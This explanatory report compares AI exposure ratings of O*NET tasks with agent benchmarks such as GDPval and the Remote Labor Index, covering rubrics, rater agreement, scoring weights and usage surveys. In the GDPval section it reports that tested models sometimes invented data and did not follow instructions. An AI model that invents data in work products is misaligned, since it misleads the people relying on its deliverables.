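# Why AI exposure ratings of work tasks differ from how agents perform on real work

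## What are exposure ratings and agent tests?

Exposure ratings and agent tests are two ways of estimating how much paid work AI can do or help with. To make an exposure rating, a person or a language model reads a one-line description of a task and judges whether AI could cut the time it takes by a set amount without lowering the quality. Nobody attempts the task. In an agent test, researchers give an AI system a real or realistic piece of work and the files needed to do it, and graders decide whether the result is good enough.

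The two methods have produced very different results. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built an agent test, the Remote Labor Index, from real freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of those projects acceptably. By July 2026, the best agent completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

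The 80% and 16% figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure an error in either one. The 80% is the share of workers in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are rated as exposed. If every job in a country consisted of ten equal tasks and AI could speed up exactly one of them, all workers would count as affected, even though AI couldn't speed up 90% of the tasks. The estimate by Eloundou and colleagues drops from 80% of workers to 19% when the threshold rises from a tenth to half of an occupation's tasks.

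The 15.8% is a share of projects, which cover a narrower range of work than the exposure ratings. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They include 3D models, architectural plans, video and data analysis. The designers left out projects requiring physical labour or direct dealings with a client. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks from the whole US economy, including those of nurses and kindergarten teachers. They also gave partial credit for software that nobody had yet built, whereas the agents in the freelance test had only the tools their testers gave them.

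Policymakers still rely heavily on the ratings. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call the 2023 scores a central input to the debate over the future of work. They complain that policy analysts keep citing those scores without adopting the methods researchers have developed since.

### Task statements and task instances

Eloundou and colleagues took their descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET divides each occupation into one-line task statements. The 2026 release of its *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A statement is "core" if its relevance score is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Otherwise, it is "supplemental". Workers in these jobs and occupational experts supply the underlying data, which cover 912 occupations according to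 O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

A task statement names a kind of work, but nobody can do that work without particulars such as whose accounts are involved, which year they cover and what the boss wants produced. A task instance is one concrete piece of work with its own files, facts and required result.

For OpenAI's *GDPval* test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a request and a deliverable, which is the finished product requested, and about two-thirds include at least one reference file. The professionals then matched each request to O*NET's statements for their occupation. Most tasks drew on several statements, because real work isn't divided up the way O*NET divides it.

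An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as files, a browser or code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and budget. A better harness can raise a score even if the model stays the same. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second "critic" agent to find faults in the work before submission. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better harnesses as well as better models, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

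### An accountant's task

One task that O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists for accountants and auditors is to "prepare, examine, or analyze accounting records, financial statements, or other financial reports" to assess their "accuracy, completeness, and conformance to reporting and procedural standards". This description covers both a ten-minute review of a petty-cash report and a month of work on a multinational's accounts.

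This example uses only the examining part of the task, in which an accountant checks a company's financial statements for errors. The table compares what a rater sees with what an agent would receive if a tester turned the task statement into an instance. The instance is invented and modeled on those in GDPval.

| | What a rater sees | What a tested agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The work | The O*NET statement, or a shorter line such as "Verify accuracy of financial information" | A request to check the draft second-quarter statements against the ledger, correct any errors and explain each correction |
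| Files | None | The draft statements, the ledger, bank records and the company's reporting policy |
| What to hand back | A label: exposed or not, and whether only with added software | A corrected workbook and a short memo |
| Who decides, and how | The rater, by applying a definition of exposure | A grader, by comparing the agent's files with an accountant's |

The human raters in the 2023 study often had even less information than the left-hand column suggests. Many worked from the shorter lines, which O*NET calls detailed work activities, and mostly did not know which occupation a line belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rate full task statements together with the occupation's name. On their broadest measure, which counts every task that AI could speed up enough with or without added software, GPT-4's ratings put accountants and auditors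 at 100% exposure. The researchers warn beside the figure that it does not necessarily mean AI could fully automate the tasks.

### Four quantities

An accountant who hears that her occupation is "100% exposed" might interpret the phrase in four ways, only one of which is correct.

The rating means that AI could save her a good deal of time. Exposure ratings estimate this potential speed-up. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes with equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the result would not notice or care that AI had helped. If checking a set of statements used to take the accountant eight hours and now takes four, the task qualifies, but she still has half a day's work to do on it. The definition also doesn't specify whether the time saved makes her more valuable or less necessary. In practice, helping with a task and doing it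 are harder to separate than the definition suggests. When the researchers labelled tasks themselves as a check, the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could perform the core of a task or nearly all of it.

She might instead hear that AI could do the work without her. Agent tests measure this unaided success. Testers often report it as an acceptance rate, the share of AI results that graders judge usable without human edits. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the graders' standard. In the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's result as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. GDPval's graders compare unlabelled AI and human results and say which they prefer. In 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time.

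Other testers give partial marks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average against a grading rubric. That is higher than any score in the Remote Labor Index, but it doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the jobs, because work that is two-thirds right can still be useless.

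Even a very high acceptance rate would leave some of the accountant's work untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of digital work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on the tests to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not show that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

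Potential speed-up and unaided success can come far apart even on the same tasks, as GDPval's timings show. By the experts' own estimates, an average task took them 404 minutes. Checking a model's attempt took a grader 109 minutes, which is the review cost: the human time needed to check an AI result before anyone uses it. Graders preferred GPT-5's result to the human one 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues then supposed that an expert lets the model try once, reviews what comes back and, if it falls short, does the whole task over. The expected time is the model's time, plus the review, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the time for doing the task by hand:

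4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

The expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as someone working alone. GPT-5 by itself produced its results about 90 times as fast as the experts. An employer could not have predicted the 12% gain from either the 39% or the 90-fold difference in speed. The calculation also understates the time GPT-5 could save, since an accountant who could fix a flawed draft would save more time than one who threw it away.

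Observed usage is evidence from chat records or surveys that people use AI for a task, whether or not it succeeds. If our accountant pastes a ledger into ChatGPT and discards the answer, the chat record still counts as use. Usage can also lag behind what AI can do. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption a lagging indicator because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread while firms changed their procedures and governments changed their rules. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, reports on research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found workplace adoption did not match the industry's claims. That finding covers adoption so far and doesn't show how well an agent would check the ledger.

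Finally, she may fear that firms will hire fewer accountants. The effect on employment depends on much more than what AI can do, including how clients respond when a service gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do. It finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Exposure ratings and agent tests don't measure such effects, so the number of accountants could rise or fall even if an exposure rating or acceptance rate is accurate.

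### Candidate causes of the gap

Part of the gap must come from different definitions, since a rater judges whether a worker with AI could finish a task in half the time, while a grader judges what an agent produced without a worker. Errors may also contribute, because an agent can get most of a financial statement right and still fail if one wrong figure spoils the whole statement and an accountant has to spend time finding it. Splitting jobs into tasks may be another cause, since Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks depend on others and that a list of tasks may omit skills the job requires. Missing information matters too. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The tests also have faults, including narrow coverage. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of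 the US economy*, 29 AI benchmarks together cover 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks.

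## How is a task rated as exposed, and how firm is the rating?

Many current exposure ratings copy or adapt the method that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. Their rubric, the written instructions for raters, describes the AI of that year. Raters had to imagine a worker with average expertise, a laptop, the usual software and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. That model worked only with text, could handle about 2,000 words of background and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Raters then gave each task one of four labels.

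| Label | When a rater should use it | Examples in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0: no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task requires a lot of human interaction | Repairing faulty products after an inspection |
| E1: direct exposure | The model can halve the time by itself, through a chat window | Translating text, summarising medium-length documents, writing code |
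| E2: exposure with added software | The model may not halve the time by itself, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would | Searching an organisation's internal documents, negotiating contracts |
| E3: exposure with images | The model saves significant time once it can also read and create images | Reading text from PDFs, editing digital images |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their results, and E2 means both from here on.

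Some of the rubric's worked examples are generous. Negotiating contracts is rated E2 on the grounds that each side could write down its position and have the model resolve any disputes, though many people would first have to adopt new tools. Prescribing allergy medicine is also rated E2, even though a person still has to make the final decision. A rater who followed these examples would call a task exposed even if the most important part was left to a human.

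The 50% threshold also obscures differences in how much time AI saves. A task counts as unexposed if AI saves 45% of the time, and as equally exposed whether AI saves 50% or 99%. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

### The raters and how far they agreed

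Eloundou and colleagues labelled the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors labelled the rest. The contractors were familiar with what AI could do because they had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models before. But they didn't come from a wide range of occupations, and the researchers warn that this could have biased the contractors' judgement of how well AI would perform in jobs they didn't know.

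An early version of GPT-4 then labelled all 19,265 task statements in O*NET at the time. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its labels closer to a set of human labels, so it wasn't a fully independent check on the human ratings.

For 80.8% of tasks, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on whether the model alone could halve the time the task takes (the E1 label). Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each gave the label to only about one task in seven, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

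The raters agreed much more on the broader question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, with or without added software. They gave the same answer for 82.1% of tasks, compared with about half expected from random labelling, and their answers had a correlation of 0.65. So they were fairly consistent about which tasks AI might eventually speed up, but not about which ones a chatbot alone could already speed up.

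When the researchers slightly reworded GPT-4's instructions, its answer to the broader question stayed the same for 82.4% of tasks. Rewording the instructions changed the answers about as often as replacing GPT-4 with a person did.

Both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating a few kinds of work. In meetings and negotiations, several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. Rules or custom require human judgement in counselling and some decisions. Older software can already handle tasks like making reservations, so it is unclear what a language model adds.

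### From task labels to an occupation's score

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three summary scores. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta counts both in full. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed on alpha, 19% on beta and up to 49% on zeta. The widely cited 80% figure also uses beta.

An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores:

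occupation's score = sum of (task share × task score)

A task's share is the fraction of the occupation it makes up, and an occupation's shares add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues had no direct measure of these shares, so for most results they gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Later researchers have estimated the shares from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task, or by asking a language model how long each task takes.

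GPT-4 put accountants and auditors at 100% on zeta, so it must have labelled every one of their tasks E1 or E2. E2 seems the natural label for examining financial statements under the 2023 rubric. A quarter's ledger and bank records usually run to far more than 2,000 words, and the imagined model couldn't fetch them from the company's systems. But it's easy to imagine software that would fetch them, which is all E2 requires. A task labelled E2 scores 0 on alpha, 0.5 on beta and 1 on zeta.

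To see how the formula works, take an invented accountant who spends half her time examining statements (E2), 30% writing memos (E1) and 20% visiting sites (E0). Her score on beta is:

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.55

She counts as exposed if an analyst's rule is that workers are exposed when their occupation scores above 0.5. If E2 tasks were weighted at 0.25 instead of 0.5, her occupation would score 0.425 and she wouldn't count as exposed, even though the judgments about what AI can do would be the same.

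### How much should missing software count?

E2 tasks are those that AI could speed up only with additional software. This report calls the credit they receive the integration weight, a number from 0 to 1. Alpha, beta and zeta correspond to weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much the choice of weight matters.

For this November 2026 paper, seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs from O*NET. The researchers updated the rubric to describe a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts. The agent has no custom connections to a company's internal systems, so tasks that need such connections still get an E2.

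The models rated the tasks with and without what the researchers call context. This included up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and facts about the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. It also included instructions to split each task into two to five parts and base the label on whatever takes up most of the time. This keeps a task that is mostly physical work from being rated as exposed because it includes a little drafting.

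Mouchel and colleagues then counted the US workers, shown in millions in the table, in occupations scoring above 0.5. The middle column is based on a simple average of the seven models' scores. For the right-hand column, the researchers weighted the models to bring the combined score closer to how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Both 2026 columns use the ratings made with context.

| Integration weight | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, equal weights | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude usage |
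|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both 2026 indices count more exposed workers than the 2023 index at a weight of 0, but far fewer at a weight of 1. Depending on the weight, the same labels from the same models can show that AI exposure has more than doubled since 2023 or that it has fallen by a third.

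The 2023 count is much more sensitive to the weight than the equally weighted 2026 index. Between the top and bottom rows, the count rises by a factor of more than 13 and the index by a factor of 3.5. This is because GPT-4 gave 41.4% of tasks an E2 in 2023, while the newer models, given context, did so for only 12% to 24%. Six of the seven newer models also gave more E1 labels than GPT-4 had.

The 36.2 million workers in the middle row are 27.7% of the total, higher than the 19% that Eloundou and colleagues reported. Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results, whereas Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings.

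Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on what the index is for. Someone who wants to know which workers AI can help this year should choose a weight near 0. A government planning retraining over the next decade has good reason to choose a higher one. But part of the question is factual, since researchers can check whether companies went on to build the software that raters imagined in 2023, and how long it took.

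A weight of 0 is the most appropriate for comparison with agent tests, because an agent gets no marks for what it could have done with software it didn't have. At that weight, the 2023 ratings put only about 4% of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. Much of the apparent conflict between high exposure figures and low test scores therefore comes from the credit for missing software, regardless of whether the raters judged AI correctly.

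### Would the same model give the same label again?

A language model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. It has nothing to do with how exposed a task is, so changing it shouldn't change the rating. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, May 2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0 to 1, with nothing else altered, changed more than 20% of the labels when no evidence was supplied and fewer than 1.6% when it was.

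If a fifth of the labels can change for reasons unrelated to the work, the label of a single task is not very reliable. Averages over a whole occupation will be steadier as long as changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

It's less clear that the news and research passages themselves made the labels stable. The models that received them also received facts about working conditions and instructions for reasoning through the task. Mouchel and colleagues found relevant passages for at least one task in only about 60% of occupations, so the models had no passages to rely on for the rest. The instructions and the facts about working conditions probably account for much of the stability.

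Labels can be stable and still be wrong. To check whether the new labels were better, five people compared 200 pairs of old and new labels for tasks on which the models had changed their answer after receiving the extra material. The majority preferred the new label in 70.1% of cases and the old one in 24.3%. This is encouraging, but the five had either helped write the paper or belonged to the same research group. They also often disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the November paper, Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no external human validation of their labels.

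Adding context also lowered the number of workers counted as exposed. With equal weights for the seven models and an integration weight of 0.5, the November index counted 69.0 million exposed workers without context and 39.0 million with it. Both versions used the same models and the same definition of exposure.

### Disagreement between indices

Ratings can also vary widely depending on which model applies the 2023 rubric. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rated tasks with that rubric, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that combine mental and physical work. They agreed more on purely physical or purely language-based work, where the answer is more obvious.

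Some occupations' scores have changed greatly between indexes. Court reporters scored 0.96 on the 2023 index and 0.21 on the version of the November 2026 index fitted to Claude usage, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A court reporter would think her job either among the most exposed in the country or fairly safe, depending on which index she consulted. People who are choosing a career may well read these indexes as forecasts of job losses, which they are not.

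Indices that use other methods add to the disagreement. Lund and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Frank and colleagues of a decade of exposure measures. In that comparison, the scores were only weakly correlated, and some ranked occupations in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, although a combination of five did better. These results are a reason to consult several indices, and they also mean that the choice of index can determine a study's conclusion.

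Studies agree more on the broad picture than on the rankings. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that 94% of British jobs had some exposure by 2023/24, but only 13% had high exposure, meaning a score well above 0.5. Like the American figures, these suggest that AI could help with a little of the work in almost every job and most of the work in a fairly small number. However, no British jobs were rated fully exposed, whereas GPT-4's zeta scores put 86 American occupations at 100%.

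Even when two indices agree, the reason may have little to do with AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares GPT-4's 2023 ratings with the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021), which links progress in AI to the abilities each occupation requires. The two correlate at 0.86 across 773 occupations. But both also correlate strongly with a simple index of how much an occupation depends on cognitive ability, at 0.85 for AIOE and 0.70 for GPT-4's ratings. Both correlate about as strongly, but negatively, with manual ability.

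A score that mostly separates office jobs from manual ones won't help much in identifying which kinds of office work AI can speed up, which is the more useful question. A good index should show that separation, since language models do mental work and can't lay bricks, but people already know that accountants do more mental work than bricklayers.

It can also mislead economists. If hiring falls in exposed occupations, the cause may be AI or something else that affected office work in general. Rai shows how large this problem can be. Both scores are higher in better-paid occupations overall, but among occupations with similar cognitive content, they are lower in the better-paid ones.

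A third index, by Webb, measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of tasks. Rai finds that it correlates with almost nothing in the other two indices and only weakly with cognitive content. Rai also points out that nobody has tested whether it measures AI exposure properly, so its difference from the other two doesn't necessarily make it better.

### Ratings and observed usage

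Another way to check a rating is to see whether people use AI for the task. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, Anthropic, March 2026) presents a measure called observed exposure, which combines records of Claude usage with the 2023 ratings. The results appear to show a large gap between what AI could be used for and what people use it for. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical score is 94% and observed exposure is 33%.

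Mouchel and colleagues set out the formula for a single task. In words, it is:

observed exposure = (1 if Claude's records contain at least 100 work uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if the task's 2023 score is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × (a number between 0.5 and 1 that is higher when more of the use is automated)

Because of the middle term, a task labeled E0 always scores zero, no matter how many people use Claude for it. The measure therefore isn't an independent check on the ratings. It can identify tasks that raters called exposed but few people use Claude for, but not tasks that raters wrongly called unexposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) raises the same objection to a hybrid score that mixes theoretical exposure with platform activity.

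The last term also lowers the figure. If people used Claude for every exposed task but always worked alongside it, observed exposure would be only half the share of tasks rated as exposed. So some of the gap between 94% and 33% reflects how people use Claude, as well as how many tasks they use it for. Work they do with ChatGPT or with specialised legal or medical software also doesn't appear in Claude's records.

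Anthropic's records from before the filter are more informative. In them, tasks labeled E1 or E2 account for 97% of Claude usage, although GPT-4 gave those labels to only a little over half of all tasks. This is good evidence that the E0 label usually identifies work that people don't use a chatbot for.

The rating is much less informative about tasks on the exposed side. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the 2023 scores could separate tasks with observed Claude usage from tasks without it. Suppose someone draws one task of each kind at random and guesses that people use Claude for the higher-scoring one, tossing a coin if the scores are equal. The guess would be right about 77% of the time across all tasks, but only 54% of the time among tasks that the raters had called exposed, barely better than chance. The newer indices reach 64% to 67%.

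This fits Rai's finding. The 2023 ratings distinguish reasonably well between work that suits a language model and work that doesn't, but they rank the suitable tasks poorly.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness of chat records. A classifier that matches conversations to O*NET tasks usually has only the text, not the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists for occupations employing just 2.4% of workers. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper would both be counted under this task.

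Bick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking workers directly. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents, they showed workers the ten most important activities for their occupation. Workers marked the activities they did, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. No exposure rating affects the answers, so the survey provides a more independent comparison than Anthropic's.

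By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across occupations, zeta accounts for 50% of the variation in how many workers use generative AI, beta for 40% and alpha for less than 5%. The older AIOE accounts for 53%, Webb's patent score for 23%, and a 2018 index of suitability for machine learning for less than 1%.

Alpha performed poorly even though it was meant to be the cautious score, counting only what a chatbot could do alone. Zeta, which gave full credit for software that mostly didn't exist in 2023, was a much better guide to where people would use AI three years later. One likely reason is that much of that software now exists. Chatbots can now read long documents, look things up and interpret images, all of which the 2023 rubric treated as extras. This supports giving E2 tasks substantial credit in a forecast, though it doesn't show that AI halves the time they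 take.

The survey also covers an activity close to the accountant's task, checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance. Among workers who do this, 7.9% use AI for it, compared with the 27.6% predicted from the zeta score. The activity covers many jobs besides accounting, so the figure for accountants could be quite different. Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may discourage AI use for this sort of work. Workers may also have tried AI and found that it missed errors, but the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

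Clerical jobs fall furthest below the prediction. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work, against a predicted 54%. Construction equipment operators exceed the prediction, with 60.7% saying they use it against a predicted 19.5%. The 60.7% figure is hard to believe. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so some of the most surprising results may be due to chance.

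Usage also depends heavily on the worker. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether people use AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. If one accountant uses AI to check a ledger and another doesn't, the task's exposure can't explain the difference. Low usage is therefore weak evidence that a rating is too high. High usage doesn't prove that a rating is right either, since people may use AI for a task just to save ten minutes.

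Using these records to correct the ratings can also cause problems. When Mouchel and colleagues fitted their index to Claude usage, the fitting procedure gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings, because 92% of tasks had no recorded usage and low scores matched them best. The fitted index puts 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 4.7% for the 2023 index. Part of that drop may reflect who uses Claude more than what AI can do for low-paid workers. The researchers recommend the version that isn't fitted to usage for describing what AI can do.

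### Which flaws inflate ratings, and which deflate them?

Ratings that give credit for imagined software are too high if people read them as describing what AI can do now. Raters who don't know an occupation may also overlook the parts of a task that AI can't do, especially if they see only one line of text. The rubric asks about time saved "with equivalent quality", so raters have to guess how long a worker would spend correcting the AI's mistakes. If they guess too low, the rating will be too high.

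By contrast, the age of the ratings makes some of them too low. The model that raters imagined in 2023 couldn't browse the web, open a spreadsheet or read a 50-page report. Today's agents can do all three, so some tasks rated E2 should now be E1, and some rated E0 should also be higher. Lund and colleagues estimate that the leading models' score on a broad index of AI capabilities rose by 26% between the 2023 ratings and mid-2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its own measure still depends on ratings tied to the models of early 2023.

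The threshold can also make ratings too low. If an AI saved 40% of the time on every task in an occupation, the occupation would still score zero, although employers would notice the difference. The occupation would also score zero if the AI improved the quality of the work without making it much faster.

The newer ratings also have flaws, which can make exposure look too low. The seven models in the November index are fairly small (14 to 32 billion parameters) and had to judge what larger, more capable systems could do. Mouchel and colleagues say this may have made their ratings conservative. Even the version that isn't fitted to usage rates 12.3% of the tasks that appear in Claude's usage records as E0. Many of those labels could still be correct, because most of these tasks involve some drafting or paperwork, but the slowest part of the work is something else.

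The November paper gives a rough idea of how large the opposing effects are. GPT-4's 2023 ratings give the average task a score of 0.348. With the 2026 rubric and the seven newer models, but no context, the average rises by about a third, to 0.465. Adding context about AI and the work then lowers it by about a third, to 0.311. The final average is close to the 2023 one, but the labels are quite different, with fewer E2s and generally more E1s. Since nobody attempted the tasks, these averages can't show which set of ratings is most accurate.

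## How much real work do agents complete in tests?

Much of the evidence on what agents can do unaided comes from four tests: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and the Epoch Automation Reports. In the most recent results, the best agents completed about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and just under half of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. In the Epoch Automation Reports, none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The four tests use tasks from different sources and define success differently.

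### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the four or five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. To find out which occupations were digital, they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not from its one-line description in O*NET. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more.

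The 44 occupations include accountants, lawyers and software developers, as well as registered nurses and police supervisors. For jobs like nursing, the test covers only the work that someone can do at a computer, so a high score would not measure the hands-on part of the job. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the test, includes a nursing care plan among its examples.

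Tasks in the subset OpenAI has released can include up to 17 reference files. The agent can't ask clarifying questions or get feedback on a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten know-how, or that require personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. An accountant could easily need all four to prepare one company's accounts.

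The published scores come from the released subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Graders compared the AI's work with that of a human expert from their own occupation. Each model tried every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The researchers removed model names from the files but acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models by their style. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name.

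Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score in September 2025, at 47.6%. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a model that matched the experts would score a little above 50%. If graders called one comparison in ten a tie, a model exactly as good as the experts would win 45% of the time and tie 10% of the time, for a score of 55%.

The 47.6% figure comes from human experts, but it is for a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Current models would almost certainly score higher, since OpenAI's models had been improving steadily on the test, but how much higher is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a much newer model, gives results on dozens of tests but none on GDPval.

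Newer GDPval scores may also come from a different grader. OpenAI offers a public automated grader, an AI system that predicts which result human experts would prefer. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agree with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI says the grader isn't yet reliable enough to replace the experts. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the 47.6%, which came from human graders.

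The most common reason Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini lost, according to the graders, was that they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often left out files they had promised, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 was the best at following instructions and lost mainly because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. When the researchers told it to check its work, including images of the finished pages, the black squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with such errors fell to 64%.

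A colleague could fix some of these faults quickly. But all the models also sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and those mistakes are much harder to spot in a tidy-looking spreadsheet.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They found a few dozen more projects elsewhere and got permission from their creators. After several rounds of checks, 240 projects remained.

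The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large, some taking more than 100 hours or costing more than $10,000. The average time is close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs and about four times that of GDPval tasks.

Mazeika and colleagues considered sorting the projects by O*NET's categories but used Upwork's instead, because they found O*NET's better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work. The results are therefore hard to compare directly with exposure ratings, since the projects don't come with O*NET task statements that someone has already rated.

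An agent receives the client's brief, the input files and a list of the file formats that the graders can open. In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The agent gets a reference image and a table of specifications, and has to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold.

Three evaluators then compare the agent's files with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The researchers tried detailed checklists in early trials but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

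The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each result, with a limit of 20. That is enough time to reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find a subtle error in a long data analysis. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the low scores is that the researchers rechecked every AI result the evaluators had accepted, to catch any that shouldn't have passed.

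The commercial agent Manus had the top score in October 2025, completing about six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of almost $144,000, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety. The technology news site The Decoder reported the score first published for Fable 5, 16.1%, but the Center and Scale Labs now both give 15.8%. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so the test can't yet show how much agents improved in the second half of 2026.

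Mazeika and colleagues used the evaluators' written comments from about 400 evaluations to sort the faults in the 2025 agents' work into four categories. One result could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of AI results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts or a video that stops early |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files or files that won't open |
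| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

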